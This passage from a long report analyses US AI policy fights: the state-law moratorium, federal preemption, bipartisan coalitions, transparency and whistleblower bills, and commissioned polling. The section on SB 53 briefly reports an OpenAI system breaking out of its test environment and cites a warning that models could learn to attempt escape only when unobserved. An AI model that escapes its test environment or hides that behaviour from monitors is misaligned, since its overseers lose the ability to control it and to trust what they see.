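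| Opponents | Reason for opposing the moratorium | What the deal offered them |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn | States protect children and artists while Congress does nothing. | Exemptions, subject to the burden test |
| Republican governors, Greene, Senator Rand Paul | Washington was taking powers that belong to the states. | Half the duration, with the principle unchanged |
| Bannon | Technology companies should not go a decade without rules. | Half the duration |
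| Bereaved parents | Companies could sell dangerous products without being accountable. | An exemption for child-safety laws, subject to the burden test |
| Senator Maria Cantwell and other Democrats | Companies would escape state consumer and civil-rights laws. | An exemption for laws on deceptive practices; no mention of civil rights |
| Unions | State labour rules were at risk. | No mention of labour laws |

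Critics focused on the burden test. If Tennessee enforced its voice law against an AI company, the company could argue in court that the burden was undue. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, warned that the exemption would fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about, but Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, thought it made those laws safer. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Cantwell called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", a reference to the law that shields websites from liability for what users post.

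Children's and consumer groups told Blackburn that Tennessee would lose its protections, and Bannon and others contacted her office in outrage. She abandoned the deal within a day, saying the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the entire moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July.

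### What the 99 votes measured

Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, four Republicans had to join them. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had already rebelled, and Blackburn was the fourth. Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the final amendment and might have been a fifth, but nobody knows how she would have voted on the softer version. Cruz said afterwards that his compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed. He had an interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, also thought it might have survived only hours earlier.

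After Blackburn left the compromise, a Republican who voted for the moratorium would have gone on record against state child-safety laws and gained nothing. Cruz withdrew the compromise and voted to remove his own provision. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, and he opposed the wider budget bill, so even his vote is weak evidence of support for a moratorium. A vote on the five-year version a day earlier might have split the Senate almost evenly.

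The result therefore shows how much one well-placed Republican could do with support from both sides, not that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI. The companies will probably know this when advocates cite the number as proof of consensus.

### Later attempts at preemption

A second attempt, through the annual defence bill of 2025, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump then acted without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of the broadband money, a penalty Cruz had also tried to use. Some of Trump's own supporters joined Democrats in opposing the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion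 Draft* (2026).

Opponents say a president alone cannot cancel state laws, but pressure from Washington may have led Colorado to replace one anyway. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

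Colorado's original act dealt with discrimination by automated systems, which matters much more to the left of the alliance than to the right. In his order, Trump asked Congress to leave child-safety laws alone, so conservatives who care mainly about children had less reason to defend Colorado's act. Cruz had tried to divide his opponents in the same way.

In June 2026, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte published the next proposal, a 269-page draft. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, while letting them regulate how people use AI. In return, the largest developers would have had to report serious incidents within 15 days and hire outside auditors every six months. Unions, consumer groups and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that companies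 would use the freeze to get state laws struck down in court (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

Trahan and Obernolte narrowed the clause before introducing the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but would leave state laws protecting minors in place. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois cover those same three areas, so a state could keep its chatbot law and lose the law that safety groups had fought for. Trahan's November rewrite would remove that risk for states whose laws are stronger than the bill.

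### Which allies held

State legislators, unions and privacy groups opposed both the moratorium and the three-year freeze. Blackburn never opposed preemption in general, but she had refused to give up state protections before Congress had passed any of its own. Her March 2026 draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would override conflicting state laws, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. It includes two bills that she had complained Congress would not pass, one on children's online safety and the NO FAKES Act on artists' likenesses.

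Trahan moved furthest towards the other side and has since partly reversed. Some of the firmest defenders of state laws would also accept a deal. Alan Butler of EPIC told a panel on 1 December that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed HB 286, said that states should keep control of child safety, deepfakes and fraud but leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Washington. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports both remarks. A safety group could accept Fiefia's division if Congress passed a strong law, but would lose nearly everything it cares about under a weak one.

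The industry has a better argument than it did in 2025, because some state laws now conflict. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group for technology companies, told the same panel that some laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data that such checks need. His group's other argument, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, is weaker. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that most of this is extra tax revenue and that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast people would adopt AI.

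### How the two sides work together

A common method is for a Republican and a Democrat to sponsor a bill together, as Hawley and Richard Blumenthal did with the AI Risk Evaluation Act, their bill on government testing of advanced models. Conservatives can then follow Hawley and progressives can follow Blumenthal without accepting each other's reasons. This makes it easier for colleagues to join, but they still have to want the bill, and far fewer supported this one than the same senators' GUARD Act.

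Blackburn and Cantwell's partnership on the moratorium worked better because Blackburn's vote could change the result. Advocates who want a sponsor in each party might do better to look for a member whose vote is in doubt than for one who already agrees with them.

Allies also write separate letters. The Republican governors began by praising the bill they wanted to change. In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers told the White House that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly", not slow down. Megan Garcia wrote about her son's death. None of them had to endorse the others' reasons, so each could speak freely to the people most likely to listen.

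Humans First wrote its May 2026 letter for Trump, since only he could issue the executive order it requested. The group's chair, the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, signed it with Bannon and dozens of pastors and local activists, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. They compared AI to nuclear material and aircraft, which companies cannot handle or sell without the government's permission, and warned about bioweapons, attacks on infrastructure and threats to elections. They called approval of models the kind of "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership" that Trump had always shown, as quoted in SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns*. A progressive could agree with nearly all of their demands but would never have signed a letter that praised Trump in this way.

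Some signatories also work with Democrats. Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI endorses bills from both parties, and Jason Van Beek works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Pro-Human Assembly four months later. Opponents can attack such connections, as Curtis (2026) did on the conservative site Townhall in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*. A week earlier, Public First Action, which a former Democratic congressman co-founded and Anthropic backs, had announced a $15 million campaign to win over Republicans, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

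Kremer and Bannon both had large conservative followings before any AI group wanted their help, so outside money does not make them insincere. It does make their audience more suspicious, so groups that pay for conservative campaigns would do well to disclose the funding early.

### States' rights as common ground

The argument that states should decide for themselves did the most to unite opponents of the moratorium. Greene called the moratorium a violation of states' rights, and Paul objected that it would stop states from experimenting. Cantwell said that Congress "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws". A governor could make the same argument without an opinion on AI.

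But the argument is about who should regulate, and it doesn't support a federal law. Humans First wants federal approval of models and Casar wants a federal ban, and either would take the decision away from the states. A Republican who joined the coalition to defend Arkansas's powers has no reason to support either proposal and may oppose both.

Some conservatives may become less supportive of states' rights as more states pass laws that Democrats wrote. Cruz complained that left-wing groups wanted to use "blue state regulations to mandate woke AI". After the November elections, Democrats will hold 30 governorships.

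### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute tried to give the allies shared goals to support. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which it issued in March, lists 33 principles, including that humans should stay in charge of AI and that companies should be accountable for its effects. The organisations behind it range from the AFL-CIO's technology institute and Progressive Democrats of America to the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, and also include ControlAI and SAG-AFTRA.

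The phrase "pro-human" works because people can interpret it according to their own beliefs. Steinhauser told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God made people in his image and nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind "blasphemous". A union official probably thinks first of workers, and a parent of a child. They can all agree that a machine should not take a person's place, but they may not agree on what a bill should say.

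Nearly 300 people attended the Assembly in a Washington hotel on 15 September, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Sanders told them that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue but "as American as apple pie". Bannon, who spoke next, said that citizens would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", and added, "We're not doomers". Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, found that the speakers broadly agreed on the need for safeguards but not on which ones.

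Trahan, who also spoke, represents a different kind of alliance, one between moderates. She quoted the philosopher Hannah Arendt and called her bill one in "a long sequence of small correct decisions", according to The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*. Obernolte had presented the same bill in July as a way to avoid undermining innovation and to keep the United States "the global leader in AI", Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. Leading the Future did not endorse the bill but praised the pair for working across parties. Industry accepts this alliance much more readily than the one between Sanders and Bannon, and the moderates have produced the more detailed legislation.

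### Where the partners disagree

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China on stage in September. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party and to send Chinese nationals in American laboratories home. The New Republic described an awkward silence in the room. A month later, Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Many progressives could accept the export controls but would find the visa restrictions much harder to accept. So might safety researchers, many of whom work in the United States on visas.

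The partners also disagree about federal agencies. Humans First wants an executive order, which the next president could cancel, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill would create a department that would outlast Trump. Either side can imagine a president of the other party, whether a future Democrat or Trump now, using model approval to punish a company for its politics.

That fear is strongest on questions of speech. When Blackburn said that Big Tech exploited "conservatives", she was repeating an old complaint that technology companies suppress right-wing opinion. Her draft would require audits of high-risk systems for discrimination by viewpoint or political affiliation. Progressives also want discrimination audits, but usually for race, sex or disability. Both camps could support a bill that ordered companies to test for "bias", then disagree when an agency had to define the word.

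Civil rights are an even harder issue for the alliance, because the two sides openly disagree about them. Cantwell warned that the moratorium would affect state civil-rights protections. After the moratorium failed, Cruz blamed "transgender groups and radical left-wing groups" as well as China, and did not mention the Republican governors who had also opposed it. He was probably warning Republicans against working with such groups. Civil-rights groups also have reason to worry about the alliance. They were allies in the vote, but the compromise that nearly passed had no exemption for civil-rights laws.

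The alliance is harder for the populists because of their loyalty to Trump. Speaking just before Bannon, Sanders called the president's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing". Bannon could attack the companies without attacking Trump, but a Republican in Congress who votes for the same bill as Sanders may have to explain it in a primary. On the day of the Assembly, JD Vance made such a vote a little easier to defend. He said that firms "building Frankenstein" should stop, although he wanted them to do so voluntarily, the Hindustan Times reported.

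### Is AI becoming a party issue?

The most relevant research, *How New Issues Become Polarized*, covers an earlier and calmer period. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, three political scientists, emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 per cent. The sample resembled state legislators in general, with slightly more Republicans, but people who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. The paper also examines four AI regulations that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022.

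The researchers found broad support in both parties, even for fairly controversial rules. Neither party was closely identified with the issue yet, and supporters of the bills took advantage of this by relying on academics whom both parties trusted, choosing flexible rules, and "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is the set of officials, interest groups and habits of thought around a subject such as insurance or policing. When an AI bill could fit several subsystems, a campaigner will present it as a matter for the one where the parties fight least.

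The study covered only laws that passed, so it left out bills that died in partisan fights. Its survey also predates ChatGPT. Its most useful part is a list of four things that can make a new issue partisan, each of which can be checked against later events.

Competing definitions of the problem are now a clear trigger for partisan division. After Trump's "hoax" remark, believing that advanced AI is dangerous may become a sign of party loyalty. Concern about harm to children and distrust of technology companies have not become partisan in this way.

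Stronger policy tools divide the parties more. Reports and audits can still attract Republicans like Obernolte, but the leading proposal for a ban came from two of the most left-wing members of Congress. Brad Carson predicts that every Democratic presidential candidate in 2028 will support "a pause of some kind". If he is right, Republican legislators will find it very hard to support a pause, whatever Bannon says.

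Academics whom both parties trusted matter less now that rival super PACs spend heavily on elections and opponents can link almost any witness to Anthropic, Leading the Future or a liberal foundation. The researchers also saw lobbying become more coordinated as opportunities for agreement narrowed.

The last trigger for a split is the subject legislators attach AI to. A discrimination bill like Colorado's falls into an old dispute between the parties, and consumer protection bills often do too. So far, bills on child safety and the theft of American models do not. This helps explain why the exemptions in the moratorium deal covered children and singers but not civil rights.

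On this evidence, AI is becoming a party issue in Congress, mainly over strong controls and civil rights, and partly because Trump has taken a side. It is less partisan in the states. Fiefia unseated a Republican state senator in June with 69.5 per cent of the primary vote, four months after the White House had helped to stop his bill. Voters may have chosen him for other reasons, but the White House's opposition did not stop him winning. He plans to bring the bill back in Utah's next session, where Republican legislators will have to decide whether to defy the White House a second time.

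## Why do transparency and whistleblower bills attract broader support than stricter bills?

The Utah bill that Doug Fiefia plans to revive is a transparency bill, like the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Sponsors of such bills often add whistleblower protections, which bar employers from punishing staff who report a danger. No state has gone as far as requiring a licence or a government test before release.

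### Why disclosure is easier to vote for

A legislator who votes to make developers liable for disasters, or to let an agency block a release, has to believe that a disaster is likely enough to justify the cost. She can vote for disclosure without believing this. A legislator who is worried expects the reports to reveal what is going wrong, while one who thinks the danger is invented can expect them to reveal very little, which she can then cite to advocates.

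Sponsors have to decide which risks count. The FRONTIER Act and Fiefia's bill both set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Legislators can agree on that threshold even if they disagree about how likely such an incident is.

Disclosure also burdens developers less than liability or licensing would. Leading AI companies promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would publish plans for managing severe risks, so a law requiring such plans mostly makes that promise enforceable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on published safety plans in bills from California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. A large developer can write a plan and file reports with a small team. Under a liability law it could face ruinous lawsuits after a disaster, and under a licensing law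 it might have to wait while a foreign rival released its model first.

Transparency bills also resemble rules that most legislators already know. Listed companies publish audited accounts, and companies that lose customers' data have to tell the people affected. Samuel Hammond of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation praised the FRONTIER Act for building "audit-and-disclosure infrastructure" instead of micromanaging developers. Representative Lori Trahan's office included his remark in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements.

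Finally, politicians can defend disclosure for many different reasons. The FRONTIER Act's first six sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats, explained their support in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that the bill covered only a handful of companies and spared start-ups "unnecessary federal red tape". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to the OpenAI system that had just broken out of its test environment, and said such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". Franklin and Subramanyam probably wouldn't have sponsored the same bill if they had needed to agree on how serious the emergency was.

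Republicans support some strict bills. The GUARD Act, which would ban a product for minors and create new crimes, won 22–0 in committee, probably because few senators doubt that chatbots can harm children. Disclosure requirements help a bill most when legislators still disagree about the danger, as they do over frontier models.

### What California took out

SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have made AI developers liable for disasters and required them to test their largest models, build in a way to shut them down and submit to audits. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom feared that these requirements would hold back the state's leading AI companies. In 2025, state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53, which has no liability clause and no shutdown requirement.

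After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener drew on their recommendations for the new bill, which made it harder for Newsom to refuse. The experts had recommended outside assessment, among other things. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the July 2025 version of SB 53 required yearly audits starting in 2030, to give an AI auditing industry time to grow. The sponsors still removed the audits and reduced the penalties.

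The pressure came mostly from industry. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that any state legislation would burden AI companies too heavily.

SB 53 kept its whistleblower protections. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that employees can sue over retaliation and recover legal fees, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the Attorney General.

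### What New York took out

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The Hindustan Times attributes these changes, like those in California, to industry opposition.

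MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, pointed out before Governor Hochul signed New York's bill that bringing it closer to California's would help its sponsors answer the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. The two laws are now very similar, although New York requires incident reports sooner.

### Protecting the people inside

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Its co-sponsors included Republicans Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced the House version. Grassley argued that Congress needs insiders to tell it what is happening in an industry that moves faster than legislators can.

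The bill would bar employers from punishing workers who report dangerous flaws in AI systems or breaches of federal law involving AI. A worker who lost her job could complain to the Labor Department, later go to court, and win reinstatement and twice her lost pay. She could not sign these rights away. That matters because in 2024 it emerged that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened former employees' shares if they criticised the company, a term OpenAI then dropped.

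The whistleblower bill may be the easiest AI bill to support. A company that never retaliates against whistleblowers has nothing to pay or publish, and the sponsors did not have to define a frontier model or say how dangerous one is. Jason Green-Lowe also found on his visits in 2024 that many congressional staff had assumed such protection already existed.

Even so, whistleblower protections have struggled to get through Congress. Trahan and Obernolte's discussion draft of June 2026 included whistleblower provisions from earlier bipartisan bills, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they split off from that draft in July, has none. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), called the omission odd, because the bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially but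 doesn't protect the job of an employee who does so.

The most likely explanation is procedural. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the full draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it by subject. Rules on firing employees usually go to a different committee from rules on technology.

### The five measures compared

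| Measure | Who must comply | Duties and penalties | How supporters argued for it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers; up to $1 million per violation | It follows the advice of the governor's own experts. | Enacted September 2025 |
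| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Companies should keep safety promises they have already made. | Enacted December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety plan, with an independent audit every year | The largest models need more transparency and accountability. | Passed the House unanimously; enacted July 2026 |
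| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employers of people who work on AI | No retaliation; reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Congress can't keep up without insiders. | Introduced May 2025; not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Report incidents within 72 hours; larger firms publish plans and undergo audits; up to $1 million a day per violation, and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | One national standard protects the public and keeps America ahead. | Introduced 23 July 2026; in committee |

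The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the strictest of the five, would require two kinds of outside check. Any developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own plan. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan was good enough. A company whose plan included only one weak test per model could pass the audit every year but fail the verifier's review. Parshall estimates that the top tier covers about five companies.

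The verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Disclosure lets legislators avoid this dispute, while the sponsors have left it to specialists to settle.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The text limits this power heavily, which may help explain why the bill has Republican sponsors. A first order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify the order. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds, so developers would also gain some protection from improvised orders. Brad Carson told the Hindustan Times that supporters may have to compromise on several points, including how easily the government can shut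 down a model.

### Are the narrow laws too weak?

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that California has no systematic way to check whether developers follow their published plans, so officials have to rely on the press, whistleblower tips and their own suspicions. The group opposed copying the law nationally, but Governor Newsom himself, whom it quoted, said SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

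The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was the first serious test of California's SB 53. The fact that it happened during an evaluation only partly explains why OpenAI did not have to report it to the state. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The exception for evaluations applies only to deception. The break-in would not have counted as loss of control even outside a test, because nobody was hurt.

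According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a late amendment added the condition about death or injury. The condition probably seemed harmless in 2025, but it left the law unable to deal with the first famous case. If the sponsors had kept it out, OpenAI might have had to report the break-in as a loss of control.

The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so any loss of control would count. Parshall reads this as covering every model that breaks out of its test environment, but he wants the sponsors to define "loss of control" so that companies can't argue otherwise. He also warns that the rule could backfire, because developers could reduce the number of reports either by training models not to try to escape or by accidentally training them to try only when nobody is watching, and outsiders could not tell which had happened.

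A stricter rule might not have produced a faster report in July. The reporting deadline would run from when a developer had good reason to believe an incident had occurred, and OpenAI's account was public less than 72 hours after the company worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The deadline matters more for a company that would prefer not to disclose an incident.

The bill also would have given the government little power to follow up on incidents. Parshall points out that it gives officials no right to demand documents or compel testimony. Air crash investigators in the United States have had those powers for decades, and he wants something similar for AI.

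### Does disclosure lead to stricter rules?

Supporters of narrow laws reply that disclosure can lead to stricter laws later. Reports show what goes wrong, and legislators may respond to documented problems even if they would not act on predictions. MultiState called SB 53 a small step that later policymakers could build on. Legislators have written the same expectation into bills. In the findings of an Illinois bill related to SB 315, the sponsors write that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Subramanyam called the FRONTIER Act "only the first step".

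Illinois is the best test of this argument so far, and it supports only half of it. The state's legislators passed compulsory yearly audits in May 2026, eight months after California enacted its law without them, so the rules did become stricter as they spread. But California's reports cannot have contributed much to this, because its law had been in force for less than five months and the first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

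A better explanation is that companies got used to the rules. OpenAI warned against state AI laws in general in 2025, but a year later it endorsed Illinois's SB 315, including its audit requirement. By then it already had to publish a safety plan in California, so having someone audit it added only a modest cost. Illinois legislators could also point to a working law elsewhere, which Californian sponsors could not.

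No reporting law produced the evidence that moved Congress in 2026. Hugging Face described the attack first, and OpenAI published its own account five days later. Houchin was quoting the news, not a government filing. Incidents can change what legislators are willing to support, but we don't yet know whether confidential reports will do the same when no victim speaks publicly.

A narrow law can also make a stricter one less likely, since a legislator who voted for it can tell constituents that the problem is being handled. California has so far moved from no audits of frontier developers' safety plans to voluntary ones under SB 813. The argument that narrow laws lead to stricter ones also assumes that states will remain free to pass stricter laws, which the federal bill puts in doubt.

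### The bargain over state laws

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The sponsors evidently meant to override laws already in force, though a state might argue that the text spares them because it forbids only "new substantive obligations".

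In exchange, supporters of regulation would get verifiers who judge whether a plan is adequate and a federal power to suspend a model. No state has either. Republicans and developers would get one rule instead of several. Whistleblower protection is not among the three areas, so California's employees would probably keep their right to sue, but engineers in states without such a law would have no comparable right.

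Many safety advocates thought the trade worth considering. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he wanted some flaws fixed. The sponsors had already made a concession by narrowing the freeze in their June draft. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Americans for Responsible Innovation responded to the July version with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

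Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their plans, but the ban on state rules has no start date and would presumably apply at once. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, asked the sponsors to leave state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready. Parshall adds that nothing ties the ban to the federal duties. If a court struck down the federal disclosure rules, for instance as a breach of free speech, the states might still be unable to enforce their own.

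On 19 November Trahan released an outline of her rewrite, which would override only weaker state laws, an approach Broadband Breakfast calls floor preemption. Lau and colleagues report that she also wants more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build new models with little human involvement.

A floor is hard to apply when neither law is clearly stricter. California's 15-day deadline is plainly weaker than 72 hours. But Illinois requires a yearly audit of firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while the bill's criteria also include spending on AI, so each would cover some companies that the other misses. Someone would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single clauses, and a company that disagreed with the decision could sue.

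Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had still not agreed to the changes by 1 December. A single national standard was the main thing he could offer business-minded Republicans, and a floor would weaken that offer. If Trahan drops the floor, she risks losing the unions, state legislators and privacy groups who rejected her June draft. After the midterms, she can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, she needs at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and the bill then needs Trump's signature.

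The July version had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By the end of November, Trahan had not published the full text of her rewrite, and the House had not voted on either version. If neither passes by January, she will have to reintroduce hers in a House that her party controls.

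## How is commissioned polling used in lobbying, and do legislators respond to it?

In May 2026, while Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were still drafting their federal AI bill, the Tech Oversight Project polled 866 likely voters in Obernolte's California district and 637 in Trahan's Massachusetts district, and publicised the results in a statement attacking the draft (Tech Oversight, 2026). In commissioned polling like this, a group with a stake in the result pays for an opinion survey and uses it in its lobbying. Unlike a message test, which helps a campaign choose its argument, a commissioned poll is used to argue that a legislator's own voters already agree with the group.

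### From the question to the congressional office

The AI Policy Institute polls regularly on advanced AI and publicises its work jointly with the AI Policy Network, the lobbying group that endorsed the kill-switch bill. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, polls on AI and children and on state laws. Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute also commission surveys. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, is the most active industry group in commissioning polls. AI developers also sponsor them. In a Massachusetts poll sponsored by Anthropic, 75 per cent of voters said they would support a state AI bill then before the legislature, according to GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026).

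A group commissioning a poll first chooses a polling company and a population, usually registered or likely voters, because legislators care most about them. The company recruits people from online panels and weights their answers to match the electorate. The next step, writing the questions, matters most. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters that June, asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent.

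The full question wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) helps explain the range. The 59 per cent came from a question on government testing that included a critics' argument about federal influence over private companies and slower development. The 78 per cent came from a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, with no argument against the standards. Agreement reached 86 per cent for a guaranteed "off switch" on the most powerful systems, but that question only asked whether people agreed or disagreed with a statement, and survey respondents tend to agree. All three results are real, but a lobbyist who cites only the 86 per cent is relying on the question that was easiest to agree with.

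The group then breaks the results down by party or place. In February 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) covered 3,969 likely voters in eight states and, in a separate survey, ten competitive House districts. If the states had equal samples, each had about 500 people and a margin of error of roughly six points, so a headline figure for one state is much less certain than the national figure. Tech Oversight avoided this problem by polling two districts separately.

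Polling reports are most likely to overstate their case when they break results down by party. *The AI Safety Majority* states in one heading that more than 65 per cent of Republicans supported every oversight measure tested. But it also reports Republican support of 61 per cent for government-led standards and 49 per cent for shared standards with allies, a discrepancy that an aide who checks will easily find.

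Finally, the group has to get the result noticed. It can give a news outlet the figures first, as the AI Policy Institute did with TIME in 2024, or write an opinion article. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, released a poll in late 2025 during a campaign that it says sent Congress more than 61,000 petition actions and a letter from over 250 groups (Demand Progress, 2025). Public Citizen collected dozens of other groups' polls into one document, in which it warned that any lawmaker aligned with the AI industry was "on the wrong side of public opinion".

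### One series of polls through the preemption fight

On 18 June 2025, while the Senate was debating the moratorium on state AI laws, the Institute for Family Studies and the polling company YouGov asked 763 people who voted in 2024 whether they supported legislation to block states from regulating AI for ten years. According to the institute's article *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, 55 per cent opposed it, 18 per cent supported it and 27 per cent were unsure. The article also said that Americans had not known about the provision when the House passed it a month earlier. Many respondents had probably never thought about the moratorium before the poll.

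The Institute for Family Studies published the poll result about a week later, a few days before Marsha Blackburn abandoned her compromise with Ted Cruz. It has since written that the moratorium failed after "serious popular backlash". But Common Sense Media had already released a poll in May, and many other groups were pressing Republican senators at the same time.

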